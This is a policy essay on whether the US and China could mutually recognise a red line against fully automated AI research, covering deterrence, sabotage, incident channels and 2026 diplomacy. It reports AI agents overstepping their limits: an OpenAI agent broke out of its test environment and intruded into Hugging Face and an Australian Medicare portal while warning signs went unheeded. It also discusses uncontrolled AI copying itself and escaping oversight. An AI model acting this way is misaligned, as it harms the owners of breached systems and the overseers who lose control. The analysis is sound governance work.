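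States often agree on a rule without agreeing on why they need it. Trump and Xi could accept that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI even if they disagreed about how often AI makes mistakes. But VOA notes that no written statement from their talks included that understanding. Rivals with different reasons especially need a precise text, because they cannot settle hard cases by appealing to a common purpose. For example, a state that feared domination would object to a rival's very powerful system even if the rival fully understood the system. A state that feared only loss of control would not object to that system, but it would object to a reckless project in a country too weak to dominate anyone.

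The two fears also affect a state's own behavior differently. Suppose A still puts the risk at 5% but regards domination as a loss of 60 instead of 10. A would now lose about 28 in a mutual race instead of 4.5, so it would give up a lot for an agreement. But if B held back, A would still gain 5 by racing alone, because the winner can't be dominated. A's compliance would therefore need closer checking than B's, since B would keep the line for its own safety and A would keep it only to bind B.

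An agreement on this red line would be most stable if the leading state feared losing control of its AI and the trailing state feared domination. The leader would have its own reason not to race, and the laggard would have little chance of winning a race. The agreement would weaken as the laggard caught up. It would be much less stable if the leader was confident in its control and only the laggard feared a disaster, since the laggard could restrain the leader only with threats or rewards.

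The present rivalry fits neither case neatly. Kyle Chan said in September that existential risk from AI is not a major issue in Chinese policymaking, according to Prensa Libre. He sees the two countries' concerns converging on cyberattacks, biological weapons and non-state actors. These concerns could support other agreements, but they are a weak basis for a red line on automated research, because criminals can misuse AI even when people fully oversaw its development.

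Different reasons for slowing down can also help a government save face. Delaney suggests that if the United States gave in to threats, it could say it was slowing down because of its own safety worries. This would make the concession easier to defend at home. But a rival could not tell whether the United States feared its own AI or only an attack, and fear of an attack would fade once its datacenters were well defended.

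### When one side believes it has solved control

A state's fear of its own AI could also fade. Patell and Guest warn that a convincing promise can become outdated when a government's aims change. Beliefs about control may change even faster than aims, because a single research result could change them.

Suppose both states are keeping to the red line, with the risk of losing control estimated at 20%, when A develops a new method of control. If the method works, the risk falls to zero, and if it fails, the risk stays at 20%. Racing alone becomes worthwhile for A once it thinks the method is more likely than not to work, because a 50% chance of success lowers the risk to 10%. A state could therefore break the agreement while still estimating an almost 10% chance of losing control.

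B would tolerate this only if it gave the method at least a 37.5% chance of working, which would lower its own estimate to 12.5%. If A puts that chance at 60% and B at 30%, neither of which is an extreme view, A races and B attacks. A would not expect the attack, because by A's estimate B would lose only about 16 from the race, less than the 20 it would lose by intervening.

The stakes could strengthen A's temptation to defect. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), which examines how mechanisms built into chips could enforce agreements, notes that states would probably rather be conquered by people than destroyed by AI, and concludes that this could make defection more tempting in some cases, particularly when the risk of catastrophe is low. A state that believed it had solved control would think that risk was low and would mainly fear conquest.

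A could try to reassure B by sharing the method, but B would have trouble checking it. Patell and Guest explain that a rival would need to know how a state's known AI systems behave and that the state has no hidden ones. Anyone with access to a model's weights can also easily undo some common safeguards, so passing a test would not prove that the model would stay safe. A method that lasted through many generations of successors would be even harder to develop and verify. A might not want to wait, especially if the race was close, which is when Roussel and colleagues expect the temptation to cut corners to be greatest.

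A might argue that it had to cross the line for safety. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe the view that alignment research needs more capable AI, both to study and to do some of the work. This is a serious argument for continuing research, but it does not justify removing people from it. They also count preventive war as a danger separate from misaligned AI. A's method would not reduce that danger unless B believed it worked.

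If B did come to believe in the control method, the main reason for keeping the red line would disappear. If both states put the risk of losing control at 2%, racing alone would be worth 8 to each, and they would be back in a prisoner's dilemma. They would be much safer from a loss of control, but either could still try to dominate the other. Rivals would therefore need to agree on who would judge a claimed solution, and what limits would remain if it worked, before either had one. After that, the state with the method would have a strong interest in quick approval, and its rival in delay.

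## Deterring a state that may have lost control of its own project

A state that wrongly believes it has solved control may discover its mistake only after it has crossed the red line. Its rivals may then be threatening a government that wants to stop the research but cannot.

David Abecassis lists seven conditions for successful deterrence in *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the dangers of superintelligence. The last is that the target responds to costs and benefits. A government that has lost control of a project can meet this condition and still fail to comply. It may know exactly what its rival will do and badly want to avoid it, but its engineers can't switch off a system they can no longer access. Deterrence therefore also requires that the target be able to do what its rival demands.

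### Threats before and after the line

The economist Thomas Schelling, who coined the word "compellence" in *Arms and Influence* (1966), pointed out that it differs from deterrence in timing. A state that wants to deter can announce its response and wait. A state that wants to make a rival stop something already under way usually has to set a deadline, and it may inflict harm until the rival complies.

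The timing of a deterrent threat is especially important for automated research. Before a project starts, a government can comply by not allowing it. Once the project is running, an order to stop has to pass from ministers to executives, then to engineers, and finally to the AI systems. If a rival waits to make its threat until the state has crossed the red line, the government may no longer be able to comply.

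### Three kinds of control that can fail

A government may lack the legal power to inspect or stop its companies, or be unwilling to use that power. Abecassis suggests that some governments may let private firms continue because they fear that interfering would spoil their own chance of winning. A foreign threat could still lead such a government to pass new laws or take over a datacenter, and it can also influence the company's executives. After an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained directly to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. The US government has far more power over OpenAI than the Australian government does, but a company with customers abroad has reason to listen to foreign governments too.

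A company may also lose control of its research process even if its executives obey the government. Its staff may no longer know what thousands of AI agents are doing, or which results rest on a mistake. A threat can still influence the executives, but they can reliably carry out only simple orders, so a rival would do better to demand something like the shutdown of a whole datacenter. The executives could not remove one dangerous line of research from work that nobody understands.

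If people lose control of the AI system itself, nobody at the company can comply with a rival's demands, however severe the threat. The threat might still influence others who could limit the damage, such as the owners of datacenters that run copies of the system.

*Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (Generous, Cook and Pruet, 2025) argues that threatening the system instead would probably not work. The three write from Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons. They point out that deterrence relies on an adversary that perceives threats, weighs consequences and changes its behavior to avoid punishment. They think a highly capable AI outside human control is unlikely to share those incentives, and that even military force may lose its effect once the AI can copy itself and secure its own computing power.

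This argument is plausible but untested, and an AI system with a goal might well respond to a threat against that goal. Assurance is a bigger obstacle, since people are unlikely to promise to leave an uncontrolled AI system alone in return for good behavior. A system that expected people to shut it down either way would gain nothing by obeying.

To illustrate how the three kinds of control combine, suppose a government has a 90% chance of making its companies obey, the companies have an 80% chance of making their research processes follow new orders, and people have a 50% chance of stopping a system that is already slipping out of their control. If these chances are independent, a government that wants to stay behind the line has a 72% chance of succeeding (0.9 × 0.8), while one that has crossed it and wants to go back has only a 36% chance (0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5). A harsher threat might raise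 the 90%, because ministers would press their companies harder, but it would not raise the 50%.

### How late a builder can find out

Two incidents in 2026, neither of them a runaway research process, suggest that a government or company may not know it has something to stop. One happened while OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills, and the other while an OpenAI agent was looking up figures on medical spending.

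According to The Straits Times' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*, an OpenAI agent tried to break out of its test environment around July 9, and the intrusion at Hugging Face lasted from July 11 to July 13. On July 16, Hugging Face announced in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that an autonomous AI agent system had broken into part of its infrastructure. The intruder had accessed a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, but Hugging Face found no evidence of tampering with its public models.

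Hugging Face noticed the attack, contained it and disclosed it publicly before OpenAI realized that its agents were responsible. The two companies first communicated about it on or around July 20, and OpenAI (2026) made its role public on July 21. Some of these dates come from anonymous sources, and OpenAI has complained of "several inaccuracies" in the reporting without specifying them. But Hugging Face's co-founder, Thomas Wolf, confirmed the dates of the intrusion and the first contact.

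OpenAI acknowledged in its own technical report that it had missed or failed to act on several warning signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Evidently, oversight can fail because nobody understands the signs a laboratory has recorded, as well as because monitoring is inadequate.

The second incident took much longer to surface. On June 19, Australian time, an OpenAI agent broke into a portal that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from emails and text messages that the government released to parliament. OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by August 12, after a review of billions of agent runs. It notified Services Australia, the agency that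 runs Medicare, on September 10 by emailing an inbox meant for public tip-offs. Staff noticed the email about 36 hours later. The news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office and the national cybersecurity coordinator.

The damage was small. The agent had seen aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patient records. Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles called the impact "relatively minor" in Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. Albanese still said OpenAI had taken "way too long" to tell his government. The company attributed the delay after August to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*.

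OpenAI discovered the June Medicare breach during a review prompted by the July incident at Hugging Face. Without that incident, it might have learned of the breach much later or never. Hugging Face found the intruder before OpenAI did, whereas Services Australia apparently learned of its own breach from OpenAI. A state worried about a rival's project therefore cannot count on the builder to warn it, or on noticing the trouble by itself. The incident channel that Washington and Beijing have agreed to set up will need to let each side ask about suspected incidents as well as report its own.

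Suppose the victim in July had been a Chinese company, and Beijing had given OpenAI five days from July 13 to call off its agents. OpenAI could have sincerely denied having any such agents, and the deadline would have passed before it learned otherwise. Beijing would have had trouble telling this denial from a lie. Washington could not have settled the matter either, because it depended on the company for its information. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI models carry out hack in hours that may usually take weeks*, an unnamed source told Bloomberg only that OpenAI had been in contact with the US government since it learned of the breach.

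Both cases are imperfect guides to a recursion. Intelligence services would watch a rival's largest AI project much more closely than anyone watched a statistics website, and a company might monitor its most important research better than a routine test. But a recursion would involve far more agents, and their work would be far harder to follow.

### Whether rivals would have time to respond

Hendrycks and Khoja summarize Abecassis's fear as a recursion that would take "days to weeks," though he gives no figure himself. They answer that it would probably take months to years, which would give rivals "plenty of time to disrupt" it.

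The Medicare case makes that answer less reassuring. OpenAI's email arrived 83 days after the breach, and the prime minister's office heard 92 days after it. A recursion that takes "months to years" could take three months or two years. A state that learned of it that slowly would have no time left in the first case and most of the time left in the second.

Governments would also need time to respond after they learned of a recursion. Suppose a rival needs four weeks to notice one and two more to confirm it. It then takes three increasingly severe steps, waiting two weeks after each to see whether the builder backs down. It would take the third step ten weeks after the recursion began. That would leave about sixteen weeks if the recursion lasted six months, but a six-week recursion would end just as the rival took its first step.

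Hendrycks and Khoja's interval also ends with superintelligence, but people could lose control well before that, because an AI system does not have to surpass humans at nearly everything to escape from a laboratory. In the same essay, they write that a developer might gain an overwhelming lead, or suffer a devastating loss of control, "only shortly after undertaking machine-speed AI research". This is hard to reconcile with rivals having plenty of time to disrupt the project, unless they begin to act before the recursion starts.

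Abecassis would object to a red line at fully automated research even if recursion were slow. He argues that this is about as late as a state could possibly react, because so little separates acceptable uses, such as autonomous software development, from a decisive advantage. A state could also approach the line in steps so small that no single one seemed to justify a response. He would rather draw the line much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or the concentration of computing power in datacenters, and accept that this would delay some of the benefits of AI.

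His proposal also helps when a state might lose control of its project, because the builder's government could still obey at an earlier line. Its rivals could then rely on deterrence and would not need compellence. But an earlier line loses much of the appeal of a red line on automated research, since a state could no longer keep all of its chips and its AI-assisted work. Hendrycks and Khoja would fall back on earlier lines if the one on automated research leaves too little time. That is reasonable if recursion is slow, but if it is fast, states may not learn that they needed an earlier line until it is too late to draw one.

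Waiting for certainty is therefore dangerous, but a state that acts without it may attack a harmless project. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) describes how a fearful state might see a rival stockpile chips for an ordinary cloud computing service, mistake this for a rush to build superintelligence, and sabotage the project. The rival might then retaliate. If each side expects the other to make such a mistake, each has a reason to strike first.

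### Punishing a state or disabling its project

Punishment loses much of its point once a government cannot comply. Sanctions or missile strikes on unrelated targets could ruin the country without stopping the AI system. If the government expected punishment even when it tried its best to comply, it would also have less reason to try.

Punishing a state that has lost control might still deter others. If losing control excused a government from the consequences, others would have less reason to be careful, and some would claim to have lost control of projects they were running deliberately. A rival could reduce this problem by threatening punishment for carelessness and concealment, which a government can usually avoid, rather than for failing to stop a system that nobody can stop.

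Disabling the project may still make sense, because it does not require the builder to do anything. A rival that cuts power to a datacenter slows the AI systems inside whether or not anyone there controls them. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that such attacks are feasible because datacenters are too large and hot to bury easily and most laboratories have poor security.

Abecassis expects sabotage to cause only delay, because developers can go back to the last version of a model saved before the damage. Even Stuxnet, the cyberweapon that damaged Iranian nuclear centrifuges, probably affected just 11% of the machines it could have reached. In the war games he has seen, which he admits are a small sample, the United States and China often sabotage each other's AI projects, but the projects continue at a slower pace.

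If a state attacks a rival's datacenter because it fears being dominated, it gains little from the delay, since a determined rival will repair the datacenter and start again. The delay may be a good deal more useful if the attacker fears loss of control, because a builder whose system has just escaped its control may not want to start again. It would also give engineers on both sides time to work out what went wrong.

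However, sabotage has to be much more thorough if the system has already spread. Suppose copies are running in twenty places and an attack has an independent 90% chance of disabling each one. On average, it would disable about 90% of the system's computing power, which would be a serious setback for a project that needs all its computers to make progress. But the chance of disabling all twenty copies is only 0.9²⁰, or about 12%, and one surviving copy might be able to make more. An attack on the original datacenter is therefore most useful before the system spreads, which is also when the attack is hardest to justify.

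The builder's government could also mistake the attack for the start of a war. If it did not yet know that it had lost control, it would know only that a rival had struck an important national asset. The rival might sincerely call the attack self-defense and still fail to convince the builder. Generous and colleagues ask how escalatory such a strike would be, and whether AI companies and their scientists are legal targets if an army uses their systems. They don't claim to know, and recommend that states agree on norms before a crisis.

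Sabotage could also interfere with the builder's efforts to contain the system. Engineers would need their monitoring tools, records and connections to outside computers to find out where the system had spread. A cyberattack could disable the monitoring tools but leave the system running, and a missile could kill the people who understood it best. Before attacking, a rival would want to know whether the builder was trying to contain the system or protect it, and might have only days to find out.

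Hendrycks and Khoja recommend starting with milder sabotage, partly to tell the builder that it has crossed a line. If the builder hardens its project and ignores demands for transparency, they write, others will have "ample confirmation of the rival's belligerent intentions". This inference is sound only if the builder can respond. A government that has lost control may also ignore demands, because it does not know what its company is doing or is too embarrassed to admit it. Its rivals could mistake incompetence for aggression and escalate against people who could no longer comply.

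### Why a frightened government would hide trouble

A state building AI could clear up the confusion by admitting what had happened, but doing so might provoke the attack it feared. AI Frontiers points out that states have a similar incentive to understate their progress.

Suppose a government discovers that an AI system is slipping out of control. Failing to contain it would mean a loss of 90, as in the earlier illustration. The government has a 60% chance of containing the system alone and a 90% chance with foreign help. Its expected loss is 36 (40% of 90) if it hides the trouble, and 9 (10% of 90) plus the expected loss from an attack if it asks for help. If an attack would mean a loss of 45, the government should ask for help as long as it thinks the chance of an attack is below 60%.

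Now suppose the problem is at an earlier stage, when the government has a 95% chance of containing the system alone and a 98% chance with help. Its expected loss is 4.5 if it hides the trouble and 1.8 plus the expected loss from an attack if it asks for help, so it should ask only if it thinks the chance of an attack is below 6%. A government that fears sabotage will therefore tend to keep quiet while the problem seems manageable and ask for help only once it is desperate, even though help is most likely to succeed early.

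Companies have their own reasons to stay silent. OpenAI was preparing for a possible stock market listing when its agents broke into Hugging Face. It came forward, but after Hugging Face had announced the attack and the FBI knew of it. The Medicare case is better evidence of candor, since OpenAI reported a breach that the Australian government had apparently not noticed. But OpenAI could choose when and how to report that breach, and it had much less to fear from Australia than a laboratory would from a hostile state threatening to destroy its datacenters.

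According to Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI*, the Australian government has accepted recommendations that companies be required to report cyber incidents and model misbehavior immediately. It also plans a regulator that can evaluate models and impose penalties. The rules are due to form part of legislation in 2027, and OpenAI and Anthropic have told the Australian parliament that they would welcome a duty to report breaches by their agents. Such laws would strengthen a government's control over its companies, but companies cannot report incidents they have not discovered.

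### Helping a rival regain control

The same illustration shows why a rival might offer help. If foreign help raises the chance of containing the system from 60% to 90%, it reduces the builder's expected loss by 27. If the rival would also lose 90 in a catastrophe, helping reduces its own expected loss by the same amount, so it should be willing to help even if it otherwise dislikes the builder. A rival that feared only the builder's dominance would not have this reason to help, and might be glad to see the project fail.

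A rival could help in some ways without the builder having to let foreigners into its laboratory. It could search its own networks for copies of the system, shut down any it found, and block the system from renting more computers. Generous and colleagues recommend preparing dedicated teams and resources in case a malicious AI escapes human control, and studying such systems on a computer with no network connection. They have American security in mind, but a country could offer the same teams to a rival.

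Hugging Face used a Chinese model to analyze the July attack after the safeguards on proprietary AI models had blocked its requests. The company was only choosing a tool that worked, and it didn't ask a government for help, but its choice shows that the best available help can come from a rival country.

Closer cooperation would be harder, partly because inspectors could learn a competitor's secrets. Generous and colleagues also warn that developers train AI on public discussions of how to detect and counter malicious AI, which they compare to giving an adversary one's war plans. Rivals would therefore need to share enough about containment to help each other while keeping the details out of future training data.

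Two states could also agree that either may ask the other to halt a particular datacenter for 48 hours. The state asking wouldn't have to prove that anything was wrong, and the other could comply without admitting fault. If each could make four requests a year, a datacenter would be halted for at most eight days, or about 2% of the year. A state might still time its requests to disrupt a rival's most important work, but it would be less tempted if it had to halt a similar datacenter of its own for as long. Regular halts would also show a government whether its orders reached the machines, ideally before a failure could cause serious harm.

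Immunity for disclosure would reduce the incentive to hide incidents, but Australia has to balance this against its wish to hold companies responsible. Its taskforce was to consider whether the Medicare breach involved a crime, and Marles said the breach "definitely does raise questions about whether the law has been broken". A company that expects prosecution will consult its lawyers before reporting, which may delay the report by weeks. A fair compromise would protect a company or state that reports quickly and cooperates, but not one that conceals an incident or repeatedly ignores warnings.

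A state that lost control of its AI project would find a rival's promise not to punish it easier to believe than a promise not to sabotage the project. The rival would give up little by forgoing sanctions for an accident, because sanctions would not help contain the system. It could also promise to offer help first, and to disable the project only if the state refused the help or failed to contain the system by an agreed time. Reporting an accident would still be risky for the state, but less risky than hiding it.

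The Cold War offers a precedent for helping a rival keep control of something dangerous. In the early 1960s the United States began fitting some of its nuclear weapons with locks that kept anyone without the right code from setting them off. The Kennedy administration deliberately let Moscow learn of the locks, hoping the Soviets would adopt similar ones. Soviet weapons aimed at American cities would be just as deadly if a rogue officer launched them, so Washington had an interest in Soviet leaders keeping control of them.

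The locks were unusually easy to share. American officials could explain the idea without revealing how to build a better bomb, and the Soviets could use it without letting anyone inspect their weapons. By contrast, a method for controlling AI may also make the AI more useful, so a state could reasonably hesitate to give it to a competitor. Engineers also understood the weapons they were locking, whereas nobody yet knows how to build an equally dependable lock for an AI system that designs its own successors. Finally, the Americans shared the idea before anything had gone wrong, so the Soviets did not have to admit to an accident or ask their enemy for help.

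## What it would take for rivals to recognize the line together

Washington could tell Moscow about its nuclear locks without negotiating, because each lock made both countries safer no matter who installed it. A state takes a bigger risk if it alone stops short of fully automating AI research, since its rival may continue and get ahead. Two rivals would find it easier to stop if both recognized the same red line.

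### Four conditions

Rivals recognize a red line mutually when four things are true:

1. Each side accepts the line for its own projects.
2. Each knows that the other accepts it.
3. Both expect a similar response to a breach, whichever side commits it.
4. A state that complies is safe from attack.

A government can accept the line by passing a law or giving orders to its laboratories, but this does little to reassure a rival that doesn't know about it or doesn't believe it. In the earlier model, two frightened states raced because each thought the other was unworried. They could have avoided the race without being certain that the other was worried, so a believable commitment can help even if nobody can fully verify it.

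If Washington would sabotage a Chinese project but only fine an American company for the same research, Beijing would see the line as a limit on China. Washington's responses should stop the research about equally fast in both countries, though the methods can differ, since a government can close a domestic laboratory by court order.

Safety from attack matters most to a state that isn't afraid of its own AI. Suppose an attack would cost such a state 45, and racing alone is worth 5 to it, as it was for the state that put the risk at 5%. If its rival attacks with probability a when it complies and b when it races, it does better to comply when

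45(b − a) > 5

so b has to exceed a by more than 11 percentage points. A rival with a 60% chance of attacking in either case gives the state no reason to comply. A rival that never attacks a compliant state, and has only a 15% chance of attacking after a breach, gives it enough. Michael Mazarr's proposed pledge not to preempt AI progress could provide this kind of safety if both sides made it conditional on staying behind the line.

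### From a tacit understanding to a treaty

Rivals could recognize a line in several ways, which differ mainly in how each side learns what the other has accepted.

| Form | How each side learns of the other's acceptance | Main weakness | Earlier example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tacit understanding | It watches what the other does | Nobody has agreed where the line is | American and Soviet restraint toward each other's spy satellites in the 1960s |
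| Parallel declarations | Each announces its own limit | The two limits may not match | American and Soviet withdrawals of short-range nuclear weapons, announced in 1991 |
| Joint statement | Both approve the same words | Usually nobody has a right to check | The 2026 declaration by Trump, Xi and Putin on nuclear war |
| Treaty | Both ratify detailed duties, sometimes with inspections | It takes long to negotiate, and states can leave | The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which the United States left in 2002 |

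A tacit understanding would work poorly for automated research because neither Washington nor Beijing can see whether the other's researchers still understand their work. American and Soviet leaders, by contrast, could see whether their satellites were still working.

Parallel declarations are a more promising start. In September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced that he would withdraw most short-range nuclear weapons from deployment, and Mikhail Gorbachev answered with similar steps eight days later. Neither had to negotiate a text or appear to give in. Two leaders could likewise announce that their own laboratories must ensure people can explain and stop AI research. But Bush and Gorbachev did not arrange inspections, so each side remained unsure how much of its pledge the other had carried out.

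A joint statement would do more to settle the wording, though it would still leave open how states would respond to a breach. A treaty could cover all four conditions in detail, but an American president needs two-thirds of the Senate to ratify one, and AI may change a great deal before negotiators finish.

### The 2024 understanding on nuclear weapons

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima, Peru, on November 16, 2024. According to Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes*, the White House announced that they had "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The official Chinese summary made the same point. KIOS's *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI* (2024) notes that China had never made such a statement before. Each government published its own account, so the understanding was closer to two parallel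 declarations than to a joint statement.

Both leaders publicly accepted the rule for their own weapons. Neither could check the other's command systems, and the White House's statement includes no response to a breach and no benefit for complying. They could still agree because neither gave up much. A president or party leader already wants to keep the decision to start a nuclear war, and would probably want to keep it even if the rival let a machine decide. The promise also left both armies free to use AI for almost everything else.

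The two governments had briefly resumed talks on nuclear arms, but these stalled, and The Straits Times' *China, US should work together to promote AI development, governance* reports that little further cooperation on AI had followed the promise by the spring of 2026. A promise that is easy to make is also weak evidence that either side would accept a more demanding one.

Xi was far less accommodating about limits on technology. At the same meeting he attacked American export controls as "small yard, high fences". He also named "China's development right" as one of four red lines that the United States must not challenge, according to the account published by China's Ministry of Commerce. These red lines apply only to American conduct. An American proposal that seemed to restrict China's progress in AI would therefore conflict with Beijing's existing red line on development. A rule would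 have a better chance if it let China keep its chips and its AI-assisted research, and bound American laboratories as tightly as Chinese ones.

### The 1986 convention on nuclear accidents

A reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded on April 26, 1986. The Soviet government publicly acknowledged the accident only two days later, after a Swedish nuclear plant had detected the radiation. Five months after the explosion, the members of the International Atomic Energy Agency adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident. The Soviet Union, the United States and China all joined it.

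The convention requires a state to notify others "forthwith" if an accident releases, or is likely to release, radioactive material that could endanger people in another country. The state must also report when and where the accident happened and what is known about its cause. Reporting accidents with nuclear weapons is voluntary.

Each government accepted the duty for its own reactors and could see that the others had ratified it. Each also had good reason to expect that radiation sensors abroad would reveal a serious accident anyway. The convention sets no penalty for failing to report an accident. But on the same day, states adopted a second convention on helping countries after nuclear accidents, so a government that reported one could expect assistance. It also had little reason to fear an attack, because an accident did not break any rule in the convention.

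The convention was urgent after Chernobyl, and it was easy to accept because it demanded little. States could still build reactors of any size and design. They gave up only the option of keeping quiet about accidents, and secrecy had just served the Soviet Union badly.

The convention is a good model for the incident channel that Washington and Beijing have agreed to set up, but a much weaker one for a red line, because it takes effect once something has gone wrong. By then, people may already have lost control of an AI system. A red line could still borrow the convention's rule that the duty to report begins when harm abroad is likely, before it has happened. Two states could agree to report a project whose staff could no longer explain or stop it, even if it had not harmed anyone. Foreign sensors would not detect such a failure, so reporting would depend much more on the builder's honesty.

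### Why a limit on research is harder

Neither precedent made a state slow down in a race it hoped to win. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also separated limits on military AI from the AI race on November 20, 2026, when he described an understanding between Trump and Xi that people should be involved in military decisions made by AI. *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’* (Frudd, 2026) reports that when an interviewer asked how the two countries could limit military AI while the United States tried to win the race, Bessent called these "two very different" matters. He said of the race, "We must stay ahead," but said that keeping people involved in major military operations had "nothing to do with competition".

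A red line on automated research would not allow that separation. People would have to keep up with the research, which could slow the leading laboratory just when its lead seemed most valuable.

Bessent probably separates the two too sharply even for military AI. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that the Chinese army has tried to use AI to decide faster than its adversaries. A rule that keeps people involved would slow those decisions. Liao also warned that without clear limits on which decisions people must make, commanders under pressure could come to rely on the machine's recommendations. The managers who approve AI research without reading it face a similar temptation. If Washington and Beijing turned their military understanding into precise rules and kept to them, that would be useful evidence that they could accept human oversight even when it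 slows them down.

Rivals have sometimes agreed to limit weapons that could give either an edge, as the United States and the Soviet Union did with missile defenses in 1972. But each side could watch for the other's large radars and launch sites by satellite. The Biological Weapons Convention of the same year banned the development of germ weapons but didn't provide for inspections, and the Soviet Union signed it and then expanded a secret program. A laboratory that lets its AI systems work unsupervised would be closer to the biological case, because the breach would happen indoors, where satellites couldn't see it. A state would have more reason to comply than the Soviet leaders evidently had, but only if it feared losing control of its AI systems.

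### The talks of 2026

When Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, AI was a minor subject in public. The White House fact sheet on the summit, *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), covers Boeing aircraft, beef and rare earths and does not mention AI. On May 19 the Chinese foreign ministry announced that the two leaders had agreed to a dialogue on AI between their governments, according to People's Daily Online's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Bessent had already spoken of a "protocol", particularly to keep AI models away from "non-state actors", an aim both governments can easily support because it restrains neither of them.

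Both governments endorsed "strategic stability" at the same summit, but the Council on Foreign Relations' *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* points out that they define it differently. Shared wording about a red line could hide a similar disagreement. The new board for managing trade also seemed to leave AI and advanced chips out of its discussions.

China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reports that the teams talked about AI again during trade consultations shortly before Xi's September visit to Washington. The summit then produced the incident channel and a regular dialogue. Both the Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), which quotes the White House fact sheet, and Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) describe the dialogue as a way to exchange views on AI's risks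 and benefits.

The White House also claimed that the leaders had agreed to use Trump's preferred name for AI, "super intelligence" (SI). China's foreign ministry replied only that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*. The disagreement is minor, but it shows that two governments can leave the same talks with different accounts of what they accepted. If that happened with a red line, each might later accuse the other, in good faith, of crossing it.

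Trump also ruled out some of the openness that a shared line would need. After the summit, he told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes" and led China by at least a year, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. "I'm not looking to open it up," he added. He was talking about sharing a technological lead, and inspectors could in principle check human oversight without taking a model with them. But they would have to see enough of the research to worry any president in his position.

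The channel's usefulness will depend on what the two sides decide to report. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and that the two would then need a common threshold for telling each other. Kyle Chan expects them to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Melanie Sisson, Chan's colleague at Brookings, would also count accidents and unexpected behavior during AI research. Her category could include a laboratory that had lost track of its automated researchers, even if this had not yet caused the harm that Chan's would probably require.

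In October Foreign Minister Wang Yi went further than the September texts by proposing that China and the United States "jointly discuss globally applicable rules and standards" and keep AI under human control, according to Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026). Before the next summit, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for "keeping human judgment firmly in command", according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. Both remarks could apply to AI research, but neither man mentioned it.

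When Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19, Xi urged the two countries to work together to "ensure that AI remains under human control", according to a Xinhua account quoted by Rediff (2026). In a television interview the next day, Bessent described their understanding on military AI in two ways. He first said that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", and later that no "major military operation" should begin without a person. The first version would cover a drone that picks its own target, while the second might not. No written statement from the talks includes either version.

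The leaders did agree on a text about nuclear war. Anews' *Trump, Xi agreed humans must stay in charge of AI military decisions* (2026) reports that on the same day Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin jointly declared that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". Washington and Moscow had used that sentence since 1985, so it needed little new negotiation. There is not yet an equally familiar sentence about AI research.

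Trump announced at a press conference on November 20 that he and Xi had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI. Frudd writes that they agreed to implement the guardrails, while Sputnik's Chinese service reports Trump as saying that the two would draw up safety rules together. If Sputnik's version is more accurate, the guardrails did not exist yet. Trump told Fox News that both leaders wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", but not if these would "destroy trillions of dollars of value". The White House had not answered the Epoch Times' request for more detail when the newspaper published its article.

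The official statements about these meetings that the two governments have published, or that reporters have quoted, don't mention automated AI research. By late November the two sides had agreed to talk about AI's risks and to report incidents, and apparently to keep people involved in military decisions. They had not publicly accepted any limit on how their laboratories build AI.

### Three proposals for a common rule

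Others have proposed much more demanding rules. The strictest are in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The paper proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition to stop AI from becoming more capable before it can automate AI research. The halt would last until developers could build superintelligence safely, which might take decades.

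The draft would ban any training run above 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, four times the limit. Anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep their chips in a monitored facility. The coalition would also restrict research into better algorithms, because these can make AI more capable without more computation.

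This agreement would prohibit far more than a red line on oversight would. A laboratory whose staff understood every detail of a new model still could not train it above the limit. A state that worries only about unsupervised research would be giving up a lot, but the rule would be easier to check, because inspectors can count chips and measure how companies use them much more reliably than they can measure how well people understand a model. Scher and colleagues also doubt that anyone could safely supervise the approach to superintelligence with present methods.

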